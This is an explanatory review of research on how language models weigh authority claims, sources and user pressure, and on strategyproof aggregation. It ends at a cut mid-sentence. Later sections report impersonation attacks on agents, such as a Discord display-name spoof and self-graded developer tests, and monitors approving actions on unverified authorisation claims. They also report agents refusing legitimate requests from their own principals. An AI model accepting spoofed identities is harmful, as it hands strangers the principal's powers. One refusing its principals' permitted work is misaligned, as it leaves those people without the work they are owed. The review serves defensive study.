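An AI system usually sees a person's job title rather than a record of how often they are right. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on questions in medicine, law and mathematics. Each question was followed by one line saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular option was correct. Each field had four ranks, and the person endorsed the right answer in some versions and a wrong one in others.

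The clearest results came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical questions. It scored 54.3% without any endorsement, and its score then changed by these percentage points:

| Who endorsed an answer | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
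| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Mammen and colleagues call this pattern authority bias, but the model's response to the physician's endorsement is easy to defend. If the physician is equally likely to be right on every question, the endorsement improves the model's score whenever that likelihood is above about 48%. The model's response to the first-year student makes less sense, because the student's endorsement lowered the score even when the student was right.

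Some of the other results are noisier. On the same medical questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18 points *higher* after a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than with no endorsement. The extra line must have affected the model for some reason other than trust in the student. The models also had to choose an option without first writing out any reasoning.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) asked eight models trivia questions and let them answer in their own words. The study then added a note to each question a model had answered correctly, saying that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The note flipped between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok-4.20) of the correct answers in seven of the models, but only 0.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion flipped fewer answers than a "verified" one.

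They then compared the note with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. For four of the models, the share of wrong answers rose by these percentage points:

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |

The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.5, where the user had 85% as much effect as the source, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both.

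These flips don't prove that the models trust sources too much, because "verified" suggests that somebody has checked the answer, which would be a good reason for a model to change its answer. But nothing in the prompt showed that anyone had checked, and a receptionist can type "verified" as easily as a pharmacist can. The comparison with the user also changes both the source and how certain the claim sounds, since "verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure".

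### Why a title sometimes makes no difference

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about expertise. They tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters with a user who always believed a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. When users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts such as professors, the claimed level changed no model's agreement rate by more than 4.4 percentage points.

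One likely reason is that in this experiment the title belongs to the user, who speaks in the first person, while Mammen and colleagues gave it to someone else. Wang, Li and colleagues found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe". If the user's opinion alone already has a strong influence, a title can't add much to it, but it can add more to a third party's opinion, which has less influence to begin with.

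The choice of models probably matters too, since the seven included older ones such as OPT and Pythia. Wang, Li and colleagues examined the internal activity of two of the others and found it much the same for all three levels of expertise, which suggests that the title had little effect. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 also ignored the self-declared expert in Kumar and Chopra's test, but they ignored the opinion as well as the title.

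This could produce bad results at the clinic. The pharmacist who writes "I'm the pharmacist, and these two are unsafe together" is a user claiming expertise, while the receptionist who pastes in "According to a verified source, they're safe" is citing a source. A model that behaved as GPT-5.4 did on trivia would give more weight to the receptionist's message.

### One internal signal or two?

Kumar and Chopra also tested whether models use the same internal machinery to defer to sources and to users. A model represents a prompt internally as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists over prompts with a source's endorsement and over prompts without one, and took the difference between the averages as the "source direction". They found a "user direction" in the same way. To remove a direction **v**, scaled to length one, from a list **h**, they replaced **h** with

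**h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**.

The table shows how much each removal changed the rate of agreement with wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Answer from a source | Answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
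| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place, so a model trained to resist pressure from users may still trust "verified" notes too much. The separation is weaker in reverse. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

Shapira and colleagues found more overlap between deference to users and deference to reliable sources in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that most supported agreement with mistaken users. The models then also responded less to experts, textbooks and tool results, including when those sources were right. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the parameters matched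 the original selection. With new samples of user examples, 70% to 85% matched.

The two studies are compatible if deference to users and deference to sources rely on some shared mechanisms and some separate ones. Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

### Is the model just unsure?

An unsure model *should* be easier to persuade. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, argue that earlier studies mistook some of this reasonable flexibility for sycophancy. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using the entropy

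*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of samples that gave answer *a*. *H* is zero if the model always gives the same answer. They then offered the model a new option, always a wrong one, and asked it to choose between that and its first answer. These are the average percentages of cases in which the models switched:

| Subject | All questions | Same answer every time | Answers varied |
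|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3 | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 26.6 | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 12.6 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 19.2 | 16.2 | 29.9 |

Uncertainty affects how often models switch answers, and in some models the effect is large. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the economics questions it answered consistently and 77% of those it answered inconsistently. But leaving out the uncertain cases lowers the average switching rate by only two or three points, so uncertainty explains only a small part of the switching that earlier studies would have counted as sycophancy.

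The rest may not be sycophancy either. The new option wasn't on the list the model first chose from, so a model might switch because it rates that option as more plausible. Guo, Yan and colleagues found more switching when they offered options that the model had rated as plausible.

Attributing the new option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists made Mistral 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 switch more, even on questions the model had always answered the same way. In GPT-5.4, the attribution changed only how switching rose with uncertainty, which is closer to what a calibrated model would do.

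*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that a switching rate combines. A model's *lead* is the log-probability it assigns to its own answer minus the log-probability it assigns to the suggested one. The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

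They measured both in 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training made the lead two to twenty times as large. The trained models therefore changed their answers less often, though they didn't generally give other people's claims less weight.

The untrained models already ranked sources sensibly, for example by putting a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons, five pairs of models and four sets of questions, the order was the same before and after training in 196 of 200 cases. But the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" shifted the models' answers toward B at least half as much as a professor's endorsement did, and sometimes just as much. Much of these models' apparent deference to a professor is therefore just a reaction to seeing the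 option mentioned.

When "I think the answer is B" came with the question, the trained models followed it in 12% to 52% of the cases they had got right, but when a user sent it after the model had answered, they followed it in 61% to 100% of cases. OLMo-2 abandoned all of its firmest answers, which uncertainty can't explain. Qwen2.5 gave up nearly all of its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones, so assistant training doesn't necessarily stop a model's certainty from affecting whether it gives way.

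A model can lose accuracy by listening to good advice if it doesn't properly account for its own knowledge. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a source of fixed reliability helps a model on questions where the model has little knowledge and harms it where the model has a lot. A rational listener would lose nothing on average, since it could give the advice as little weight as it deserved. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was up to 21 percentage points lower than such a listener's, and Gemma-4-31B's was up to 26 points lower.

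### Is the user just another source?

Shapira and colleagues argue that models defer to users for the same reason they use any other information in the prompt, and that models are sycophantic when they give a user's unsupported claim too much weight. In one test, the user and an outside source such as a professor backed different wrong answers. Models that changed their answer usually chose the one from the more credible source.

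In another test, the models were told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. They followed the user's mistake about as often as when the user could see the answer. That counts against the idea that the models are trying to please the user in the moment. Training on human approval could still have created the habit, because a habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend of the user, so they seem to give some weight to the user's role itself.

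If models' deference to users is linked to their deference to credible sources, reducing sycophancy may make them harder to correct. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggestion that contradicted their answer. Half of the suggestions would have fixed a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. The resistance that makes Opus 5 hard to mislead also makes it hard to correct, even with a textbook. Prompts that told models to resist users' opinions also made them less responsive to credible sources.

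Guo, Yan and colleagues recommend that an assistant for physicians yield to correction fairly easily and that one for patients keep its answer when challenged. The clinic's assistant hears from the pharmacist and the receptionist in the same channel, so it can't use one setting for both. It needs to yield to the pharmacist on drugs without yielding to everyone.

### Track records and motives

An accuracy figure in a prompt is only another claim. A better test would let a source be right or wrong several times in a conversation, then measure how much weight the model gives its next statement. The closest experiments test something slightly different. *Epistemic Context Learning* found that models can usually identify their most reliable peer from past interactions, but they can do this without knowing how much better that peer is. The reliability memory that Feng and colleagues built also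 scores the content of each new answer, so an adviser with a good record can still lose to one with a better answer. Their results don't show how a model would use the same record without this help.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how models respond to an adviser's motives. Six leading models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that knew the right answer and either helped the models or tried to mislead them. The models could not see the adviser's aims.

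Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, but malicious advice lowered it by an average of 40.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks and only 10 on the coding tasks. The figures for individual models are rough because the test had just 24 tasks, four of them involving websites, but the average drop is too large to be due to chance.

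The models could often tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), every model's average rating was negative for malicious advice and positive for helpful advice. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar gap in six models, which reliably spotted fabricated statistics in isolation but accepted them when weighing several sources that disagreed. Some noted the fabrication in their reasoning but still endorsed the source.

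Showing a model an adviser's motive helps only partly. Robinson and colleagues cite work by Wu and others in which models allowed for an adviser's incentives well in controlled settings but less well in realistic ones, such as online advertisements. In tests by Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, small models moved slightly towards a person's answer even when the prompt described that person as trying to mislead them.

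Robinson and colleagues got better results by using the models' own judgments. Their software prompts the model to rate each piece of advice and uses Bayes' rule to turn the ratings into a running estimate of how useful the adviser is. It then compares this with an estimate of how well the model would do alone to determine whether to follow the advice. This helped the models recover most of the performance they had lost to malicious advice while keeping much of the benefit of good advice.

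## Can the weighting be made safe against people who misreport?

A pharmacist who knows how the assistant combines reports can tailor a report to get the result they want. A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want or believe. Misreported preferences and misreported beliefs need different defences, because the clinic can check only beliefs against the facts.

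### The mean and the median

Suppose the assistant decides how many appointments to keep free each day for urgent cases, from 0 to 10. The director's ideal number is 4, the receptionist's is 5 and the pharmacist's is 9. If the assistant takes the mean, the result is 6. By reporting 10 instead of 9, the pharmacist raises it to 6.33, closer to their ideal. If each person reports the number that brings the mean closest to their ideal, given the other two reports, the director reports 0, the receptionist 5 and the pharmacist 10, so two of the three reports are false.

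The median is 5 whether the pharmacist reports 9 or 10. The pharmacist can move it only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from 9. This argument requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning each person has one ideal number and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces the result to Hervé Moulin and notes that even a group acting together can't manipulate the median.

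A weighted median is strategyproof for the same reason, as long as the weights are fixed in advance. The assistant lines up the reports from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until it reaches half the total. If the pharmacist moves from 9 to 10, their weight stays on the same side of the result, so the result doesn't change. The weights have little effect with only three people, but more in larger groups. Among three, someone with more than half the weight always gets their number, and if nobody has that much, the result is the ordinary median.

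The incentive to misreport can return if the weights depend on the reports. Suppose the assistant treats a request for 10 as urgent and counts it three times. If the other two reports are 4 and 5, an honest 9 gives a median of 5, but a report of 10 turns the list into 4, 5, 10, 10, 10, and the median is 10. Methods that infer reliability from agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, have a similar weakness. Hao and Duan prove that people can increase their weight under such methods by reporting what they expect the majority to say instead of what they think.

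### Gibbard's theorem

The median also fails when preferences have more than one peak. Suppose the pharmacist wants 9 free appointments but would otherwise prefer as few as possible, because a few urgent cases interrupt the day without justifying a second pharmacist. Honestly reporting 9 gives a median of 5, but reporting 0 gives 4, which the pharmacist prefers.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people may rank the options in any order, a strategyproof procedure that doesn't use chance must either let one person dictate the result or allow at most two possible results. In 1978 he extended the theorem to procedures that use chance. If such a procedure is strategyproof, it must be a lottery over procedures that each have at most two possible results or let a single person's choice determine the result.

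A majority vote on whether to close at five or six is therefore safe, but a vote on five, six or seven may not be, because someone whose favourite can't win can do better by voting for their second choice. To get around the theorem, the clinic has to restrict the preferences people can have, pick at random whose choice wins, or penalise lying.

### Letting people act for themselves first

Fickinger and colleagues use the last approach. In their *multi-principal assistance game*, people first do some of the work themselves while a shared robot watches. The robot then infers what each person values and acts to maximise the sum of their rewards.

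A common way to learn from demonstrations is to match their average, which gives people the same incentive to exaggerate as the mean does. To bring the average of three numbers to 9 when the others show 4 and 5, the pharmacist would have to demonstrate 3 × 9 − (4 + 5) = 18, if the scale allows it. Fickinger and colleagues generalise this calculation to sequences of actions and show that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent misreporting.

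But a misleading demonstration may leave the person who gives it with badly done work. Let *Rᵢ* be person *i*'s reward, *τᵢ* the work they do themselves and *τ_R* the robot's later behaviour. The person then chooses *τᵢ* to maximise

β*Rᵢ*(*τᵢ*) + E[*Rᵢ*(*τ_R*)],

where β now measures how much they care about the direct results of their own work compared with the robot's. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than *M*, Fickinger and colleagues conclude that every procedure is strategyproof when β is greater than *M*. The reason is easiest to see when each person makes a single choice. Picking anything but their favourite costs them at least β, while influencing the robot can gain them at most *M*. If rewards can be fractions and the smallest gap between a person's best option and anything worse is γ, β must exceed *M*/γ.

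These conditions are hard to meet when people are nearly indifferent between their top options, but a smaller β still helps. Suppose three people vote on three options, ties are broken at random, and each person's rewards sum to 1. The pharmacist values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while one colleague votes for the second and the other for the third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 to the pharmacist on average, while a vote for the second option secures 0.4. If people only announce their votes, the pharmacist gains 0.07 by lying. If they vote by using an option, and β is 1, the pharmacist also loses 0.1 by lying, so honesty is better. The share of all possible sets of rewards that can make lying worthwhile falls from a third to a ninth.

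People can also act several times before the robot does. In an earlier version by Fickinger and colleagues, the robot takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote, so a person must lie in at least half of their turns to change it. If the best option is worth less than *C* and beats the next best by more than ε, no one gains by lying once each person has had more than 2*C*/ε turns for each action the robot will take. With *C* at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, that is more than ten turns per robot action. The robot's later actions usually far outnumber the demonstrations, which makes the condition much harder to meet.

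Fickinger and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a warning. In 2016, pranksters took less than 24 hours to train Tay to post racist comments. The researchers suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences for the writer.

The clinic's assistant could similarly learn how the pharmacist likes prescriptions sorted by watching them sort their own. It couldn't learn opening hours this way, because nobody can try out their own closing time without affecting everyone else. Even honest actions may reveal only a person's favourite. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total, but neither would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues address this by rewarding a person only for options they haven't picked before, which reveals their full ranking.

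### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

Annotators who compare a model's answers can also misreport. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One of their examples can be adapted to the clinic's leaflets. The pharmacist cares only about accuracy and the receptionist only about ease of reading. Draft *A* scores ½ on both, while draft *B* scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on ease. Honest reports give *A* a total of 1 and *B* ¾, so *A* wins. If the pharmacist pretends to dislike easy reading as much as they like accuracy, *A*'s total falls to ½ while *B*'s stays at ¾, so *B* wins.

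Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But they also use Gibbard's theorem to show that any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives annotators no incentive to misreport, can in the worst case achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward for *k* annotators, or a third for the clinic's three staff.

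Narrowing the problem gives better results. One method estimates each annotator's feature weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result given the uncertainty in the estimates. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per person, the limit on what anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The method loses some average reward even when everyone is honest, because a median differs from a mean. Adding annotators lowers the limit on that loss, but collecting more comparisons from the same annotators doesn't eliminate the loss.

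The guarantee also requires that the system can adjust each feature independently. The leaflets may not meet this condition, because a fuller description of the risks is often harder to read.

Another approach is to hold a separate vote on each question. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this is strategyproof under a similar model of preferences if a vote for an answer can never count against it. One version picks a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person would choose. The designer can set each person's chance of being picked, for instance by authority, but must do so before the reports arrive. People then have no reason to lie, even if they don't know the chances. A single model can reproduce the lottery by giving each answer as often as the lottery would.

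These rules are safe because they ignore how strongly people say they feel, but this can reduce the total benefit. Suppose a warning in a leaflet is worth 10 to the pharmacist and −1 to each of the other two. Including it has a total benefit of 8, but a majority vote leaves it out and an equal lottery includes it only a third of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. On four real datasets, including preferences about kidney allocation and language model answers, the lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best total, because the extreme disagreements that cause the worst case didn't occur.

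They also find that ordinary training on pooled comparisons amounts to such a lottery under idealised conditions, one of which is that annotators always choose the answer they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), however, cites work in which reward learning acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to others, and so gives annotators a reason to misreport. The difference probably lies in how the developer uses the reward. Annotators gain little by lying if the model gives each answer about as often as people chose it, but if it always gives the top-scoring answer, they can help their favourite by marking down its closest rival.

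### Paying for honest probabilities

When the assistant later learns the truth, it can reward accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty that people expect to be smallest when they report what they believe. The best-known one is (*p* − *r*)², where *p* is the reported probability and *r* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the pharmacist believes there is a 70% chance that two drugs are unsafe together. The table compares this rule with a penalty equal to the distance between *p* and *r*.

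| Reported chance | Expected squared penalty | Expected distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The squared penalty rewards experts for reporting their true beliefs, but the distance penalty rewards them for claiming more certainty than they have. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) shows how this can damage a group's forecast. One expert believes an event has a 49% chance and another is certain it will happen. Under the distance penalty, the first reports 0% and the second 100%, so the algorithm receives evenly split reports even though the experts' average belief is about 75%.

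In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model, experts want as much weight as possible, and the algorithm reduces each expert's weight according to their penalty. The squared penalty keeps experts honest. But if the user's own losses are measured by distance, selfish experts make the problem harder. The best truthful guarantee they found for an algorithm that always commits to one answer was a long-run loss of about 3.4 times the best expert's. They proved that no truthful algorithm of this kind can reduce that to twice the best expert's loss, which is achievable when experts are honest.

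### Competing for influence

Even the squared penalty can fail when people care about their *share* of the weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) that influence is relative, since doubling everybody's weight changes nobody's influence. Suppose the three staff members start with equal weights, and the assistant multiplies each weight by one minus half the squared penalty. The pharmacist thinks there is a 50% chance that the drugs are unsafe, while the other two both say there is no chance.

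If the drugs turn out to be unsafe, the colleagues lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the pharmacist keeps is a larger share of the total. The pharmacist therefore gains more from looking right in this case than if the drugs turn out to be safe. The pharmacist's best report is about 53%, or about 62% with nine such colleagues. Honesty is no longer the best strategy, although misreporting gains the pharmacist well under one percentage point of influence in both cases.

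Freeman and colleagues repair the rule by updating the shares directly:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *sᵢ*(*t*) × (1 − η(*ℓᵢ*(*t*) − *L*(*t*))).

Here *sᵢ* is person *i*'s share, *ℓᵢ* is their penalty, *L* is the average penalty weighted by everyone's shares, and η sets the speed of learning. People whose penalty is below *L* gain share from those whose penalty is above it, and the shares still add up to one. Because a person's new share falls linearly as their penalty rises, they maximise their expected share by minimising their expected penalty, which they do by reporting truthfully.

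With *N* people and *T* questions, the regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *N*). For three people and 100 questions, this bound is 21, compared with 7.4 for Hedge, but Hedge's bound applies only to people's reports, not their beliefs. On forecasts of American football games, the repaired rule did about as well as a standard rule that isn't strategyproof, and Hedge did better than both. The forecasts were made before the test, so it couldn't show whether people would have lied under the other rules.

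The repair works only for people who look one question ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule that keeps people honest even when they consider all future questions, and still has an average regret that falls to zero. Before each choice, the rule goes back over every past question, picks one person at random for each, and gives that person a mark with probability ½ + *ℓ*/4, where *ℓ* is their penalty on that question. It then follows whoever has the fewest marks. A smaller expected penalty always means a smaller chance of a mark, so honesty is the best strategy however far ahead someone looks, provided they regard the questions as independent. The extra randomness makes the rule slower to find the best person in a large group.

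Hao and Duan propose a simpler rule for people who give feedback on a model, which multiplies each person's weight by one minus a fraction of their squared penalty. They prove that people who want a large total weight over time do best by reporting truthfully. But the assistant uses each person's share of the weight, so the objection from Freeman and colleagues still applies. Hao and Duan also consider taking the median of the reported probabilities. This resists manipulation but can't learn to favour the most accurate person. If the pharmacist reports 90% and two other staff report 40%, the median is 40% however good the pharmacist's record is.

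All of these rules assume that people care about their influence and not about the decision itself. The pharmacist who wants to leave early gains immediately by saying "unsafe", and may value that more than some future influence. The random checks suggested earlier for gaps in the record would also discourage such lies, as long as the pharmacist can't predict which answers the clinic will check.

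### How much should suspicion reduce a person's weight?

If the clinic can't remove the motive to lie, the assistant can allow for it. Suppose the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, but there is a probability *q* that they are reversing every answer. Their messages are then right with probability

0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 0.9 − 0.8*q*.

| Chance of reversal | Effective reliability | Log-odds weight |
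|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A 20% suspicion halves the pharmacist's weight, and a 50% suspicion removes it. In the original disagreement over the two drugs, the two colleagues would outweigh the pharmacist once the suspicion passed 26%. Greater expertise can't make up for much suspicion, since at 20% even someone who never makes a mistake gets a weight of only 1.39.

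A record of checked answers quickly helps the clinic tell whether a person is reversing every answer. One correct answer lowers the suspicion from 20% to under 3%. But a careful liar would tell the truth on routine questions and lie only on an important one, so a good record should reassure the clinic less when the stakes are unusually high.

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) derives the best rule for a listener who knows how likely an adviser is to be honest and wants to do as well as possible if a dishonest adviser causes the most damage they can. On a true-or-false question, the rule sets a *trust region*, a range of probabilities around the listener's starting estimate. The listener accepts any report inside this range and treats a more extreme report as if it were at the nearest edge.

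Suppose the starting estimate is 50%, an honest adviser is equally likely to report any probability, and the listener wants to minimise squared error. If there is a 20% chance that the adviser is dishonest, the equations give a trust region from 33% to 67%. The simple discount for reversal gives different results.

| Adviser's report | After the simple discount | Under the trust region |
|---|---|---|
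| 60% | 56% | 60% |
| 90% | 74% | 67% |
| 99% | 79% | 67% |

The discount assumes that a dishonest adviser reverses every forecast, including moderate ones. An adviser trying to do the most harm would send extreme reports, so the listener can take a moderate report as honest. Under either assumption, a listener who puts the chance of dishonesty at 50% should ignore the advice. Dworczak and Smolin show that when there are more than two possible answers, an adviser can be useful even when probably dishonest, because there may be no single lie that cancels out the truth.

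The rule becomes all-or-nothing when the listener has only two actions and no other information. Suppose the assistant must hand over a pair of drugs or withhold them, the pair is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, and handing over an unsafe pair is three times as bad as withholding a safe one. The assistant should follow the pharmacist if the chance that the pharmacist is dishonest is below about 19%, and otherwise always withhold. The simple discount gives the same threshold, because at 19% a report of "safe" leaves a 25% chance that the pair is unsafe, and above 25% withholding is better.

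The clinic will often know which lie would benefit someone, and can discount only that answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pharmacist wants to leave early and will say "unsafe" whatever the truth is. An "unsafe" report should then have a weight of 1.19. A "safe" report keeps the full 2.20, because a pharmacist who wanted to leave early would not have sent it.

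## How can an assistant tell real standing from a false claim?

Even when an assistant suspects the pharmacist of lying about two drugs, it knows that the pharmacist sent the message. But people can also lie about who they are, what they are qualified to do and how many of them there are. The table lists four such deceptions and the part of the weighting scheme each one targets.

| Deception | Example at the clinic | What it attacks |
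|---|---|---|
| Posing as a principal | A stranger writes from the director's account | The link between a message and a person, and so all of that person's weights and permissions |
| Claiming a qualification | A newcomer falsely claims to be a pharmacist | The starting estimate of reliability, before there is a record |
| Using many accounts | One person says "safe" under six names | The assumption that reports are independent |
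| Saving up trust | Someone answers easy questions correctly, then lies about a dangerous pair of drugs | The assumption that past accuracy predicts the next answer |

Suppose the clinic's policy credits new pharmacists with nine right answers and one wrong one, and everyone else with one of each. A newcomer who passes as a pharmacist then gets a log-odds weight of 2.20 instead of zero, though wrong answers will reduce it. Someone who passes as the director gets the right to set the opening hours, and wrong answers won't take that away because authority doesn't depend on being right.

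### Checking identity outside the conversation

A model can't establish who someone is just by talking to them. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user told each of five AI assistants that they were one of its developers. None accepted the bare claim. The user then asked each assistant to write a test that would identify a real developer. Claude declined. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that the answers could show only what the user knew. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, marked the answers themselves and accepted the user as a developer.

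This was a very small experiment, and the three models that accepted the user gave them no extra access. But the procedure would be unsound with any model. Passing a pharmacology quiz is some evidence that a person knows pharmacology, although they might have asked another chatbot. It doesn't show that they are the clinic's pharmacist.

The software around the model should therefore check identity through a login and attach a permanent user ID to every message, because users can change their display names. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester on the chat service Discord changed their display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. In the channel they had been using, the agent detected the wrong user ID and refused to help. When the tester opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier exchange, it began preparing actions reserved for the owner. The study suggests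 including the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel.

The result of a check can also get lost afterwards. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested AI monitors that approve or refuse actions such as giving a contractor access to data. When a note claimed that a risky action was authorised but marked the claim "unverified", Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of such actions and Qwen2.5-14B approved 9%. Without the mark, they approved 60% and 98%. Part of that gap comes from the mark making the monitors more suspicious than they were when nobody claimed authorisation, in which case they approved 24% and 75%.

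Models often lose the mark showing a claim's verification status when they shorten notes for storage. In Hu's tests, five models lost its meaning in 36% to 90% of notes. When the mark was kept, Llama approved only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 70% without it. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, instead of as words that a summary can drop.

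### Telling the model who is speaking

The model still has to use the identity it receives. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested this with agents that represent one person while talking to another whose interests may differ. In one example, an agent is selling a car for $15,000, and its principal has privately said they would accept $12,000. The agent fails if the buyer gets it to reveal the lower figure, or if it refuses a reasonable request from its principal, such as summarising the principal's notes.

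The benchmark has 75 tasks. Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of them, using three versions of the system prompt and repeating the whole set five times. Nine models failed between 5.5% and 19.5% of the time, and GLM-4.6 failed 46% of the time. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed between 54% and 75% of the time, mostly by ignoring or refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of conversations. They leaked information in only 3%. The nine better models ignored or refused legitimate requests in 14% of conversations and leaked information in 12%.

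Telling the models to be suspicious did little good. One prompt described the other party as a stranger whose credentials and urgency were negotiating tactics. In the first run, that prompt reduced failures in four of the nine better models, increased them in four and made no difference in one. GPT-5's failure rate rose from 63% to 71%.

The suspicious prompt also caused an agent to mistake its own principal for the other party. In 12 conversations designed to test this, the agent wrongly refused the principal nine times. Li and Shi then had the software label each message as coming from the principal or a third party, which reduced the refusals to three. The label still worked when the other party tried to imitate it.

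These tests are small, and language models played the other party. Li also works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle disputes for customers. But the labels make sense for the clinic, where an assistant wary of a supplier shouldn't become equally wary of the pharmacist.

A model can misjudge who is speaking even when a message is correctly labeled and users can't edit the label. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that models also judge the speaker from a message's style and formatting, so they can mistake text from a web page for a user's words. The researchers built a detector that reads the model's internal activity and catches nearly all such text in their tests.

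Another defence is to hide unverified names and titles. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested 16 systems in which one AI agent delegates work to others, and found that an agent's displayed identity affected whether it gained control of a task. Hiding the identity helped most consistently, while checking before acting helped only when the system returned enough evidence.

### Enforcing permissions in code

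Harness-MU, the system by Fan and colleagues introduced earlier, enforces permissions outside the model. It has four parts:

1. The *Gatekeeper*, which is ordinary code, looks up each user's permissions before the conversation starts.
2. The *Mediator* uses a language model to plan a reply for each user, but it can't change their authority or permissions.
3. A separate *Worker* for each user writes the reply without seeing the other users' conversations.
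4. The *ComplianceChecker*, also ordinary code, replaces any reply that contains information the user may not see.

A user who types "The director said I could have this" can't change the permissions that the Gatekeeper has already set. Fan and colleagues tested the system on the access tasks from Muses-Bench, which include false claims of authorisation. All figures are percentages:

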